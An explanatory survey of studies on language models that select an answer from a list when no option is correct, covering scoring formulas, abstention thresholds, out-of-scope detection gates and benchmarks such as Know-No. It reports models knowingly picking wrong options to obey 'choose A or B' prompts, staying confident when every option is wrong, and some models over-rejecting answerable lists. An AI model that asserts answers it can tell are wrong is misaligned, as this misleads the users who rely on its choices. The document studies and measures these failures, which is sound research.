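# When no option is correct: why language models choose anyway, and how to measure and reduce it

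## Lists with no correct option, and how precision and recall record the errors

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. People also use them to choose from lists. An archivist might have a model pick a topic for each article, an examiner might have it answer multiple-choice questions, and a programmer might let it pick which piece of software to call. Sometimes no option is correct and the model should pick nothing, but it often picks one anyway. Researchers in reading comprehension, image recognition, contract review and data extraction have run into this problem, mostly under different names and with different scores, so this section defines the terms first.

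A model might be given a short encyclopedia entry about a species of frog and asked, "Which category best describes the main entity in this text?" If the options are Village, Album and Animal, a good answer is Animal. If Film replaces Animal, the list is the same length, but the model should choose no category. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026), the source of the question and labels, pairs lists in this way.

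The first version is an answerable item, because its list contains a correct option, and the second is a no-answer item. The wrong options are distractors, and the option that the dataset records as correct is the gold label. (Removing the gold label does not always leave a no-answer item. Take Sports off the list for a report on an international football match, and World may still be a fair label.) If the model can select one option or none, five things can happen:

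| The model | Answerable item | No-answer item |
|---|---|---|
| selects the correct option | correct selection | impossible |
| selects a wrong option | wrong selection | false selection |
| selects nothing | over-abstention | correct abstention |

A false selection is the simplest kind of over-selection, which also includes selecting three options when only two are correct. The false selection rate is the share of no-answer items on which the model selects any option.

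### The formula

Recall is the share of the correct options that the model selected. Precision is the share of the model's selections that are correct.

Let q be the share of items that are answerable. Of those, the model answers a share c correctly and a share w wrongly, and it abstains on the rest. Let f be the false selection rate. Out of N items the model then makes qcN correct selections, qwN wrong ones and (1 − q)fN false ones. For recall, divide the correct selections by the qN correct options there were to find, which leaves c. For precision, divide them by all the selections together:

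precision = qc / (q(c + w) + (1 − q)f)

Here is a model with c = 0.9 and w = 0.1, given four different tests of 1,000 items:

| q | f | Correct | Wrong | False | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 450 | 50 | 500 | 45% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 450 | 50 | 100 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 90 | 10 | 180 | 32% | 90% |

Recall never changes. The first row is the ordinary exam-style test, which has only answerable items, so f drops out of the formula. On that test, a model that would select something on every no-answer item scores the same as one that never would.

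On such a test, precision may add no information beyond accuracy. *Generalistic or Specific Embeddings, Which is Better?* (2026) compares search systems that assign medical codes to clinical text, with one right code per query. Precision, recall and accuracy were equal for every system that always returned a code. They differed only for BM25, an old keyword-matching method, which returned nothing for 393 of 3,664 queries and scored 0.254 on precision and 0.227 on recall.

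Models that score about the same on answerable items can differ widely when no option is correct. *Benchmarking candidate coverage* tested Jev, a model built for choosing among supplied options, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from 2024. When a list of 13 DBpedia categories included the right one, Jev picked it 97.4% of the time and Qwen 96.9%. When the right category was missing, Jev rejected 82.4% of the lists and Qwen 25.0%. A third model, Laya, rejected 84.8% of the lists with no correct option, but it also rejected 29.0% of the answerable ones, so its recall could be at most 71%.

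### Precision depends on who built the test

Precision changes with q even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, worked this out for classifiers with two classes, and the result is the formula above with w set to zero. If f is above zero, precision falls towards zero as answerable items become rare. Someone who has measured c, w and f on a test where half the items are answerable can use the formula to calculate the precision to expect when only one item in ten is answerable.

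The calculation assumes that f stays constant when q changes, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) asked models that read both images and text to classify farm photographs. They withheld the true class in 30% of the multiple-choice items, then repeated the test with seven models at 10% and 50%. Accuracy changed by up to 7.7 points. Reweighting each model's two original scores, one on answerable items and one on no-answer items, predicted every change to within 1.4 points. The ranking also changed, and Muse-Glimmer-30B would come first at 50% and fourth at 10% when the distractors came from other datasets. Ranario and colleagues recommend reporting the two scores separately, which seems clearly right.

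For a given model, f also depends on the distractors. When these came from the same dataset as the photograph (such as other diseases of the same crop), the models made false selections on 31.8% to 60.2% of no-answer items. With distractors from other datasets, seven of the eight models rejected more lists, but they did so whether or not the list included the right class.

Test builders have chosen very different values of q. In the datasets that *Know Your Limits* (2024) surveys, half of the questions in Natural Questions are unanswerable, compared with a fifth in QuAC and 1.3% in CoQA. In contract review, most questions have no answer, because most contracts lack most kinds of clause. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, ran a version of RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, on 102 contracts, asking for each of 41 clause types. Of the 4,182 questions,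 2,938 had no answer. The model found 82.2% of the relevant passages, with a precision of 8.2%. It returned something for 45.4% of the no-answer questions, and these responses made up 64.2% of its output. Recall was 84.3% for clause types that were common in the training data and 77.9% for rare ones, while precision was 23.5% for common types and 1.5% for rare ones.

The formula predicts this pattern, although its simple version does not apply exactly because this system could return many passages per question. Tekin does not attribute the pattern to rarity alone, because the clause types also differ in difficulty and in other ways. The system returned so many passages partly because Tekin had set its cut-offs to aim for 90% recall.

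### Scoring an empty answer

For a single no-answer item, recall is undefined because it divides zero correct selections by zero correct options. Precision is undefined whenever the model selects nothing, which is the correct response to a no-answer item.

One way to avoid undefined scores is to add up the counts over the whole test before dividing, as Tekin did. Scores for individual categories can still be undefined. Every contract in Tekin's test has a document name, so that clause type has no false selection rate. For source-code escrow, the system returned nothing on any contract, so its recall and false selection rate were both 0% and its precision was undefined.

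Other benchmarks set the score for these cases by rule. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which many questions have no answer in the passage. On those questions, abstaining scores 1 and any other response scores 0. A program that always abstained got an F1 score (normally a blend of precision and recall) of 48.9 on the test, compared with 66.3 for the best model at the time. *SemEval-2017 Task 3* (2019) describes a contest to find duplicates of forum questions, most of which had none. The organisers added an imaginary end-marker to every list of results so that an empty list could earn full marks. This made a system that always returned an empty list hard to beat.

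*QO-Bench* (2026) averages precision over non-empty predictions only. It also reports the share of predictions that are empty, which ranges from 17.1% to 48.8% for three of the systems. Both numbers are necessary because a system can score high on precision by rarely answering.

*Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a new score, "Null-Precision". The study used software to extract band gaps (an electronic property of materials) from 200 papers, of which 163 contained none. Null-Precision is the share of those 163 papers that the software correctly left empty, which is 1 − f counted by paper. The tool with the best F1 score had a precision of 43% but a Null-Precision of 97%, as it wrongly extracted something from only five of the 163 papers. Low precision therefore does not by itself prove that a model selects things when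 there is nothing to select. Both w and f lower precision, and only a separate count can tell them apart.

Some test builders exclude questions that have no correct option. *MUSEBENCH* (Fan, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models understand film and other arts, classed a multiple-select question with no right answers as a severe construction error, and every multiple-select question in the finished test has two to four right answers. That suits the test's purpose, but nobody can use it to measure f.

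Papers also differ in how they define precision. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) counts only answers to unanswerable questions as false positives, so a wrong answer to an answerable question lowers recall but does not affect precision. The model in the third row of the table above would have a precision of 82% under this definition, rather than 75%.

A more serious source of confusion is that some papers report the precision and recall of abstention itself, as *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) does. Recall is then the share of items requiring abstention on which the model abstains, or 1 − f. Over-selection, which lowers precision under the first definition, lowers recall under this one. The model in the second row selects something every time, so its recall is 90% by the first definition and 0% by this one.

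### Rejecting the list, not knowing, and doing as told

Someone who reads the entry about the frog and sees the labels Village, Album and Film can say that none of them fits. This is list rejection, and it requires knowing what the entry is about. Someone who doesn't know that can only say "I don't know", which makes no claim about the list. Someone told to reply with exactly one of the three labels will pick one, but that choice reflects the instruction more than the entry.

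Ranario and colleagues offered "None of the above" and "I don't know" side by side. "I don't know" made up at most 8.4% of any model's answers, and each model used it about as often whether or not the true class was on the list. When they removed "I don't know", one model, Gemma-4-31B, rejected 4.9 points more of the lists without the true class and 5.6 points more of the lists with it. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) reports a related test, in which the model keeps picking options until it picks one that means stop. Phi3-7B picked more freely when the stopping option was "I don't know" instead of "None of the above". Its recall rose from 70.2% to 73.3% and its precision fell from 83.3% to 80.9%.

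An abstention doesn't necessarily mean that the model doesn't know the answer, either. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" as a third choice to true-or-false questions brought the abstention rate to 34.5% and cut accuracy by 19.8 points on average. Many of the abstentions were on questions that the models had answered correctly before. Replacing "Unknown" with random unrelated words had a similar effect, so the word's meaning is unlikely to have been the only cause. Adding "Unknown" to questions with four options changed little. One way to control for ignorance is to test only questions that the model reliably answers correctly when the correct option is present, as *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) does.

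Forced choices are the easiest to misread, because a model may pick an option only to comply with the request. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) covers lists with every correct choice removed. When the lists had no none-option (a listed choice such as "None of the above"), Jev and a second model, Liquid d1, picked options with a mean confidence between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the dataset. When a none-option was included, models chose it on 93% to 100% of lists made of random choices, so most of the earlier picks were probably just compliance. Compliance explains much less on court cases with the original distractors, where models chose the none-option only 7% to 37% of the time.

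An unwarranted selection should count as overconfidence only if the model was free to abstain and gave its pick a higher probability than the share of such picks that turn out right. The second condition is easy to misjudge because software usually scales the probabilities of the listed options to add up to one, even when every option is wrong. A probability of 0.9 then measures how strongly the model favours that option over the others on the list, not how likely it is to be correct.

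*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports results for six models that answer questions about videos. Removing the correct answer barely lowered the models' confidence in whichever option they picked. The scaling alone could produce this result, but it cannot explain why the models also gave "None of the above" a probability near zero when it was one of the options.

### When choosing pays

Suppose a right choice gains g points, a wrong one costs k, and abstaining earns zero. If the best option has a probability p of being right, choosing it earns pg − (1 − p)k on average. This is more than zero if p(g + k) > k, so the model should choose only if

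p > k / (g + k)

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right is better than not answering. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the threshold is one half. If the penalty is three times the reward, the threshold is three quarters.

The same rule appears in other notations. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give 1 − τ points for a right answer and −τ for a wrong one, so the threshold is τ. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and a smaller penalty to abstaining. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, the model should choose an option only if its probability of being correct is above 0.8, so the decision is the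 same at 0.88 and 0.96.

On a list that may lack the answer, p is the probability that the list contains a correct option, multiplied by the probability that the chosen option is correct if it does. Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to the list containing the answer, and a 90% probability to Village being correct if it does. Then p is 0.45, and the model should abstain at a threshold of one half. The rule changes where "None of the above" is a scored answer, because a correct rejection then earns g rather than zero. The model should then pick the most likely answer, including "None of the above".

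All of this requires the model to have roughly the right p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best policy when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and Terven and colleagues point out that a scoring rule creates an incentive without giving the model the knowledge to act on it. Adjusting the cut-off on sample data helps, but a cut-off that works on one task may fail on another. In *Benchmarking candidate coverage*, a cut-off for Jev's none-option that suited encyclopedia entries rejected 92.2% of the no-answer lists in a task about emotions, but also 69.3% of the answerable ones. The cut-off tuned on emotions was so strict that Jev never rejected a list on any task.

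## Text classification with the correct label removed

*LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) was one of the first direct tests of over-selection in text classification. It removed the correct label from the options in three tasks and found that language models often chose one of the remaining wrong labels. The paper argues that ordinary tests overstate how well models classify, because those tests always list the correct label.

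The first task in the Know-No benchmark uses 1,000 short customer messages from the Banking77 dataset. The model has to match each message to one of 77 intents, or things a customer may want, such as reporting a lost or stolen card. The second task has 1,000 questions about 250 stories for young children, each with four options. For example, the model has to choose whether Tom's family bought him a cake, a car, new clothes or a baseball to celebrate. In the hardest task, the model sees about 1,000 words on either side of a missing equation in a research paper and has to choose which of four equations belongs there.

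The researchers tested GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which were among the strongest models of mid-2024, and the small open models Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B.

### Three ways to hint that nothing fits

A model may not realise that it can reject all the options, so the researchers wrote three prompts for the no-answer items. The first added "none-of-them" to the options. The second kept the options unchanged but told the model to reply "none-of-them" if it believed that no option was correct. The third only asked for the correct option, as the prompt for answerable items did. The researchers read the replies to this third prompt themselves and gave credit if the model either supplied the missing answer or said that no option was correct.

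The percentages of correct replies for three of the models, and for people, were:

| Task | Who answered | Gold label present | Hint as an option | Hint in the instruction | No hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | GPT-4o | 98.7 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 41.3 |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 49.8 | 62.2 | 60.3 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 94.2 | 43.1 | 3.8 | 50.1 |
| | People | 100 | 96 | 97 | 93 |
| Banking | GPT-4o | 69.4 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
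| | Claude 3 Opus | 65.8 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 42.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Equations | GPT-4o | 44.7 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 55.4 | 8.7 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 30.3 | 38.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o's score on the stories dropped from 98.7% to about 80% with either hint and to 41.3% without one. On banking, it dropped from 69.4% to between 1.6% and 6.2%. Four people each answered 25 story questions in every format, and their average never fell below 93%. Four people is a small sample, but the gap between 93% and GPT-4o's 41.3% is much too large to be chance. The researchers did not test people on the banking or equation tasks, so the lowest scores in the table have no human comparison.

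### OmniAccuracy

The researchers combine these results into a score they call OmniAccuracy:

OmniAccuracy = ½ × (accuracy with the gold label + average accuracy without it)

For GPT-4o on the stories, the average accuracy without the gold label is (80.17 + 80.40 + 41.30) / 3 = 67.29. Averaging that with 98.67, its accuracy with the gold label present, gives the 82.98 that the paper reports. People score 97.67, though GPT-4o was almost level with them on ordinary accuracy.

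The prompts for answerable items never contain "none-of-them", but two of the three prompts for no-answer items do. A model could therefore raise its OmniAccuracy by replying "none-of-them" whenever the phrase appeared, without using the options. If GPT-4o had done this, its score on the stories would have risen to 89.6.

GPT-4o rarely chose "none-of-them" when a correct option was available. When the researchers replaced a wrong option with "none-of-them" in 250 answerable story questions, it still got 99.6% right. Llama 3 seems to pick "none-of-them" often, whether or not the right equation is listed. Its accuracy on answerable equation items fell from 30.3% to 15.3% when "none-of-them" replaced a wrong option. It also rejected 38.9% of the equation lists that lacked the right answer, which looks like the best result in that task but may partly reflect this habit.

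### Other reasons for the low scores

A model can score low in Know-No without choosing a wrong option. When the prompt contained a hint, only "none-of-them" counted as correct, but the small open models often ignored the hint and wrote the missing answer themselves. That answer earned credit only when the prompt had no hint, which probably explains why Llama 3 scored 3.8% on the stories with the hint in the instruction and 50.1% with no hint.

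The format of the models' answers could also make them hard to score. If the options were A. Bob, B. James and C. Stephanie, and the right answer was Rick, GPT-4o tended to write "D. Rick", while other models might write "C. Rick". A program that read only the letter would record "C. Rick" as Stephanie.

The sample prompts also tell the model to return only the option, so the scores without a hint partly measure obedience.

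The main doubt about the banking task is that the shortened list may still have contained a correct label. One sample message reads "An unauthorized payment is in my app". Banking77 has separate labels for unrecognised card payments and unrecognised direct debits, and if one of these is the gold label and is removed, the other is still a fair choice. The paper reports no filter for remaining correct labels in this task, although some later benchmarks use one.

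Overlapping labels cause errors in other datasets too. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 small models on requests to a voice assistant. For 21 of them, the most common error was labeling a request to play music as a question about music. When so many unrelated models make the same mistake, the labels are probably the cause. On Banking77, with every label present, the models averaged 38.8% and none scored above 80%. Even so, overlap alone seems unlikely to explain GPT-4o's banking scores, because it would have to affect more than nine in ten messages.

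For the equation task, people did check for distractors that might be correct, which cut it from 1,449 items to 1,049. But GPT-4 had written the distractors, and the researchers kept a set of three only if GPT-4 Turbo found at least one free of significant flaws. That makes the task especially hard for GPT-4o, a closely related model.

GPT-4o also did badly on equations when the right one was on the list, scoring 44.7% where guessing would give 25%. If it could identify the right equation for a share k of the items and guessed evenly on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.447, and k is about 26%. On the other 74%, it could hardly have detected that the right equation was missing. But it rejected at most 2.9% of the lists with the right equation removed, well below 26%, so failure to identify the right answer is only part of the explanation. Such failure explains even less on banking, where a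 blind guess is right about once in 77 tries.

Arithmetic avoids both problems, because a sum has exactly one right answer and a capable model can work it out. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) reports tests of Jev, the model built for choosing among supplied options, on problems as simple as a + b − c. Jev chose the right answer 99% of the time when the list included it. When the list did not, Jev chose "None" only 7% of the time. But when the task was a yes-or-no check of the answers, Jev was right on 99% of the items with no correct option, so it had evidently been choosing options that it could identify as wrong.

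Jev's probability for "None" was still informative. Using a cut-off on that probability, chosen on separate problems, Jev rejected 79% of the no-answer lists and got 97% of the answerable ones right. Jev is a specialised model, so this does not prove that GPT-4o failed for the same reason, but it shows that over-selection can occur even when the cause is neither ignorance nor a correct label left in the list.

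### Similar tests since Know-No

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Know-No on newer models. The closest substitute is *Benchmarking candidate coverage*, which removes the correct label from the options in other datasets and offers a none-option. Its general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, also dates from 2024. Qwen rejected 69.2% of the lists with no correct label for news topics, 45.0% for requests to a digital assistant and 34.9% for emotions.

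Another task asks what type of answer a question calls for, such as a person, a place or a number. Qwen picked the right type 87.3% of the time when it was on the list, but when it was removed, Qwen rejected the remaining options only 0.7% of the time. The labels may also partly explain this low rate, since one of them covers any "entity, object, or substance", and a person is arguably an entity.

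The wording of the options also affects how often models reject a list. Replacing label names with neutral codes such as option_000, while keeping the descriptions, lowered Qwen's rejection rate by 20.0 points on news topics and by 30.6 points on encyclopedia categories. It did not change how often Qwen rejected answerable lists. On the emotion task, replacing a generic none-option about "this text" with one that mentioned emotions raised Laya's rejection rate by 25 points but did not change Jev's or Qwen's. Each of these comparisons rests on 20 texts or fewer, so the effect sizes are rough.

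### Requests outside a system's scope

A dialogue system faces a no-answer item whenever a user requests something it does not offer. Researchers call these requests out-of-scope, and the standard test for them is CLINC150, a dataset with 150 intents. Its test set has 4,500 requests that fit an intent and 1,000 that fit none.

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave this test to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from late 2025. The prompt listed the intents and let the model answer "oos" for out-of-scope. They compared it with a version of RoBERTa that they had trained on CLINC150, including examples of out-of-scope requests. The false selection rates below follow directly from their results, and the other figures in the last four rows take a little arithmetic:

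| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope requests with the right intent | 89.2% | 96.0% |
| In-scope requests wrongly rejected | about 3.5% | about 0.2% |
| False selection rate | 14.4% | 41.9% |
| Precision of the selected intents | 89% | 88% |
| Precision if half the requests were out-of-scope | 80% | 68% |

The two models look equally good on this test, where 18% of requests are out-of-scope. If half the requests were out-of-scope, Claude would do much better, assuming its false selection rate stayed the same. RoBERTa is still the better choice for a system whose users rarely make out-of-scope requests, and it is about 400 times faster.

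Claude's false selection rate of 14.4% is far lower than any in Know-No's banking task, but CLINC150 is probably easier. Its out-of-scope requests resemble none of the 150 intents, whereas when a banking message's correct label is deleted, the list still contains labels similar to the deleted one. *Benchmarking candidate coverage* includes both kinds of item for CLINC150. With five options chosen for their similarity to the request, Qwen rejected 67.0% of the lists for out-of-scope requests and 45.0% of the lists with a deleted label. Jev rejected 77.0% and 63.7%. A system that handles out-of-scope requests well may therefore still choose wrongly when someone accidentally leaves the correct label off the list.

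Naming an out-of-scope label in the prompt also helps much less when the intents are vague. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) used dialogue from television shows, with 30 intents that often overlap. Llama 3 70B had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 11.6 on the out-of-scope label. A 70B version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 35.1, and people scored 62.8.

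BERT, a much older and smaller model, reached 49.4 after training on ten examples per intent. But it got only 10.5% of the in-scope lines right, so much of that score probably came from rejecting nearly everything.

Castillo-López and colleagues suspect that long lists of intents make it harder for models to reject out-of-scope requests, so they used BERT to discard unlikely intents before giving the list to the larger model. On conversations with a hospital's receptionist robot, which have eight intents, the shorter lists raised DeepSeek-R1's F1 on out-of-scope requests from 33.3 to 45.0 and Mixtral's from 13.3 to 40.5. On the television dialogue, where the method removed about 80% of the labels, DeepSeek-R1 gained one point and Llama 3 lost one.

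The results on CLINC150 are also mixed, with list length affecting rejection in different directions for different models. When the list grew from two intents to ten, Qwen's rejection rate on out-of-scope requests fell from 85.0% to 63.0% and Jev's from 84.0% to 75.0%, but Laya's rose from 83.0% to 99.0%. Laya's rejection rate on answerable lists also rose, from 15.2% to 48.8%.

### Rejecting a request before the model answers

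A developer can put a separate check, or gate, in front of the model instead of relying on the prompt. This leaves the model unchanged, unlike fine-tuning it on label lists that omit the correct label.

*Benchmarking candidate coverage* uses a simple gate that finds the closest of all 150 intents with BM25, a keyword-matching method, and rejects the list if that intent is not on it. The gate rejected 82.3% of the lists with a deleted label, compared with 45.0% for Qwen with a none-option. It also wrongly rejected 17.7% of the answerable lists, compared with 3.7% for Qwen. When BM25 had also chosen the options, the gate never rejected a list, because the closest intent was always on it.

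A more elaborate gate comes from Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*. A small model turns every message into a point in a 384-dimensional space, where messages with similar meanings lie close together. The method splits the training messages for each intent into two clusters and gives each cluster a radius:

r = μ + λσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from the cluster's messages to its centre, and λ adjusts how far the boundary extends from that centre. The gate rejects a new message that falls outside every cluster.

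Xu and colleagues treated 75% of the intents in CLINC150 as known and the rest as out-of-scope. The system's out-of-scope F1 was 87.1 with the gate and 66.5 without it, when the next model in the chain did the rejecting. On Banking77, the gate raised the score only from 84.2 to 86.5.

They also report 95.0 on CLINC150 with only 25% of the intents known. But about three quarters of the messages are then out-of-scope, so a program that rejected every message would score about 86.

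The system was also worse at recognising known intents. When 75% of the intents in CLINC150 were known, its F1 on those intents was 66.3, compared with 89.0 for the best older method. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models that classify messages after the gate, but the score would also fall if the gate rejected too many legitimate requests.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, put the gate inside the language model. As a model processes a message, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. SCOPE finds the layer whose numbers best separate supported requests from a sample of unsupported ones, and fits a simple weighted sum that gives each message a score. It then sets the cut-off using M further supported requests, so that

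P(rejecting a supported request) ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1)

where ε is the error rate that the developer will accept. With ε at 5% and 199 calibration requests, the limit is 5.5%. The guarantee holds only if future supported requests resemble the calibration ones, and it promises nothing about how many unsupported requests the gate will catch.

SCOPE also checks whether a whole stream of messages contains more rejections than this limit allows. A running score starts at 1, rises with each rejection and falls with each acceptance. If the true rejection rate is within the limit, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer checks it.

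On Llama 2 7B, SCOPE separated supported from unsupported requests almost perfectly when they came from different domains. On Banking77, which was harder, SCOPE had to reject 18.2% of the supported requests to catch 95% of the unsupported ones. The standard detectors had to reject more than 80% of the supported requests to catch the same share.

In another test, with 38 banking intents treated as supported and 39 as unsupported, the same kind of gate caught only 4% of the unsupported requests, probably because they were too different from the sample of unsupported requests it was trained on. A version that measured distance from the supported requests caught 18%, but it also rejected all 500 paraphrases of supported requests.

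Li and colleagues compared SCOPE with other detectors, but neither they nor Xu and colleagues compared their gate with a model whose prompt includes an out-of-scope label. It is therefore unclear whether either gate would improve on a prompt like the one Rodrigues and Vas gave Claude.

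## Being told to choose when both answers are wrong

In the Know-No tests, a model could choose a wrong answer because it misjudged the options or because it did what the prompt said, and the tests could not show which. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) tested these explanations against each other by giving language models questions with two wrong answers and telling them to "Respond solely with A or B". Several models got every sum right when the correct answer was listed, but chose a wrong answer almost every time when it was missing.

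A typical question asked for 59 + 63 and offered 117 and 123, both wrong. The sums used one- to three-digit numbers. The researchers also used 400 questions from MMLU, an exam-style test covering subjects from physics to law, and 200 medical questions. No question offered "none of the above". One version of the prompt included the sentence "The answer may not be in the options", another gave no hint, and a third added "You must choose exactly one option". A control version listed one right answer and one wrong one.

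Góral and colleagues call the ability to reject both options reflective judgment, and score it like this:

reflective judgment score = (replies that reject both options + replies that give the true answer) / all replies

Every item in this score is a no-answer item, so it is roughly 1 − f, as long as writing "122" does not count as selecting something. The results on the sums, in percent, include these:

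| Model | Right answer listed | Warned | No hint | Told it must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 99 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 97.3 | 64.5 | 57.3 |
| o1-mini | 100 | 39 | 41.8 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.4 | 86.4 | 60 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.5 | 100 | 42.5 | 91.5 |

The first column of figures is ordinary accuracy, and the other three are reflective judgment scores. A one-sentence warning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 0.1% to 99%, so the model could clearly tell that the answer was missing. The same warning had little or no effect on GPT-4o. This may be because the warning does not cancel the instruction to reply only with A or B, so a model that follows the prompt literally cannot say that both are wrong.

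The pattern on MMLU was similar. The researchers also compared medical questions with arithmetic for two models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and both scored about as badly on each subject.

Góral and colleagues ran these tests in August 2024, and newer models have since replaced all of those in the table. But in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, GPT-5-mini still chose a wrong option on 46.5% of a filtered set of the same MMLU questions.

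### Before and after post-training

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then put it through post-training, which usually begins with instruction tuning, where the model learns to imitate good replies to instructions. Later stages reward it for replies that people prefer or that a program can check. Góral and colleagues argue that this process can weaken a model's ability to reject bad options, because it teaches the model to be helpful and do as it is told. They compared several models at different stages, again on the sums:

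| Model | Stage | Right answer listed | Warned | No hint | Told it must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | base | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95.5 |
| | post-trained | 89.1 | 53 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | base | 100 | 49 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
| | post-trained | 94.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | base | 100 | 90.9 | 80 | 80 |
| | post-trained | 95.5 | 88.2 | 39 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | base | 100 | 99 | 92 | 94.5 |
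| | instruction-tuned | 86.4 | 30 | 12 | 42.5 |
| | after further training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The Qwen models fit the claim well. Without a hint, Qwen2-Math-7B fell from 99% to 16%, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 40.9% to zero.

But a base model has never learned to follow instructions, and this score cannot distinguish a model that judges the options from one that ignores the prompt. A program that ignored the options and just wrote the sum would score 100%. The base version of Qwen2-Math-7B may be doing something close to that. In one sample reply, it does reject the options, working out that 59 + 63 = 122 and pointing out that 122 is not on the list, but it then makes up two more sums and starts answering them. Some of the drop from 99% to 16% is therefore probably due to the model learning to follow instructions, rather than getting worse at judging the options.

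DeepSeekMath is the main evidence against a simple version of the claim. Its score fell from 92% to 12% after instruction tuning, then rose to 100% after the last stage. So post-training can also restore list rejection, or at least whatever this score measures. Góral and colleagues describe the last stage as preference training, but their appendix lists it as reinforcement learning on step-by-step maths questions, with labels taken automatically from benchmarks. That might explain the recovery, because a model that strongly tends to work out the sum will often write the true answer, which earns full credit.

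Rejection also rose with size among models that had all been through post-training. With the warning, the three Llama models scored 0%, 86.4% and 100%, from smallest to largest. When told that they must choose, they scored 0%, 50% and 91.5%. Without a hint, however, the 405B model did worse than the 70B one. Still, post-training probably doesn't simply remove the ability to reject, since the largest model rejected 91.5% of the lists even when told to choose.

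The effect varies between subjects too. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B beat the post-trained version on sums but not on MMLU. The effect also varies between models, even with the same training method. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports on three models that read both images and text, trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. On questions that could not be answered from the image, one model refused 88.7% of the time and another 31.1%.

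### Overconfidence or obedience

A model that picks 123 as the sum of 59 and 63 may be overconfident, or it may only be following the instruction to choose. To find out which, Góral and colleagues replaced the numerical answer options for two-digit sums with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku picked a noun every time. Overconfidence is an unlikely reason to pick a noun as the answer to a sum, so obedience is by far the better explanation for these two models.

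Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-Math-7B rejected the nouns every time, though Llama had rejected only 42.5% of the lists when the wrong options were numbers. The instruction to reply with A or B was the same in both cases, so instruction-following alone cannot explain the difference. Llama may sometimes have mistaken a wrong number for the right one, and it may also have been more likely to break the instruction when the options were absurd.

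The models also do not seem to have chosen based on accuracy. When Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B chose between two wrong numbers, they picked the one closer to the true sum 53% to 55% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

Even GPT-4o often refused to choose when both answers were dangerous or foolish, such as mixing bleach with ammonia or leaving bleach in an open container indoors. The researchers wrote 50 such questions, and GPT-4o refused to choose on 88% of them without a hint and on 68% when told that it must choose, compared with 0% on the sums in both cases. Presumably its safety training had taught it to resist some instructions, but this did not carry over to arithmetic.

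If obedience is the cause, changing the instruction should change the behaviour, and it does. In one test, removing "Respond solely with A or B" raised the reflective judgment score from 9.1% to 83.6% when there was no other hint. When the prompt still included "You must choose exactly one option", the same removal raised the score from 0% to 95.5%. Part of these gains must come from the model being free to write the true sum. For most users, the true sum would be just as good as a rejection, but it doesn't prove that the model had assessed the options.

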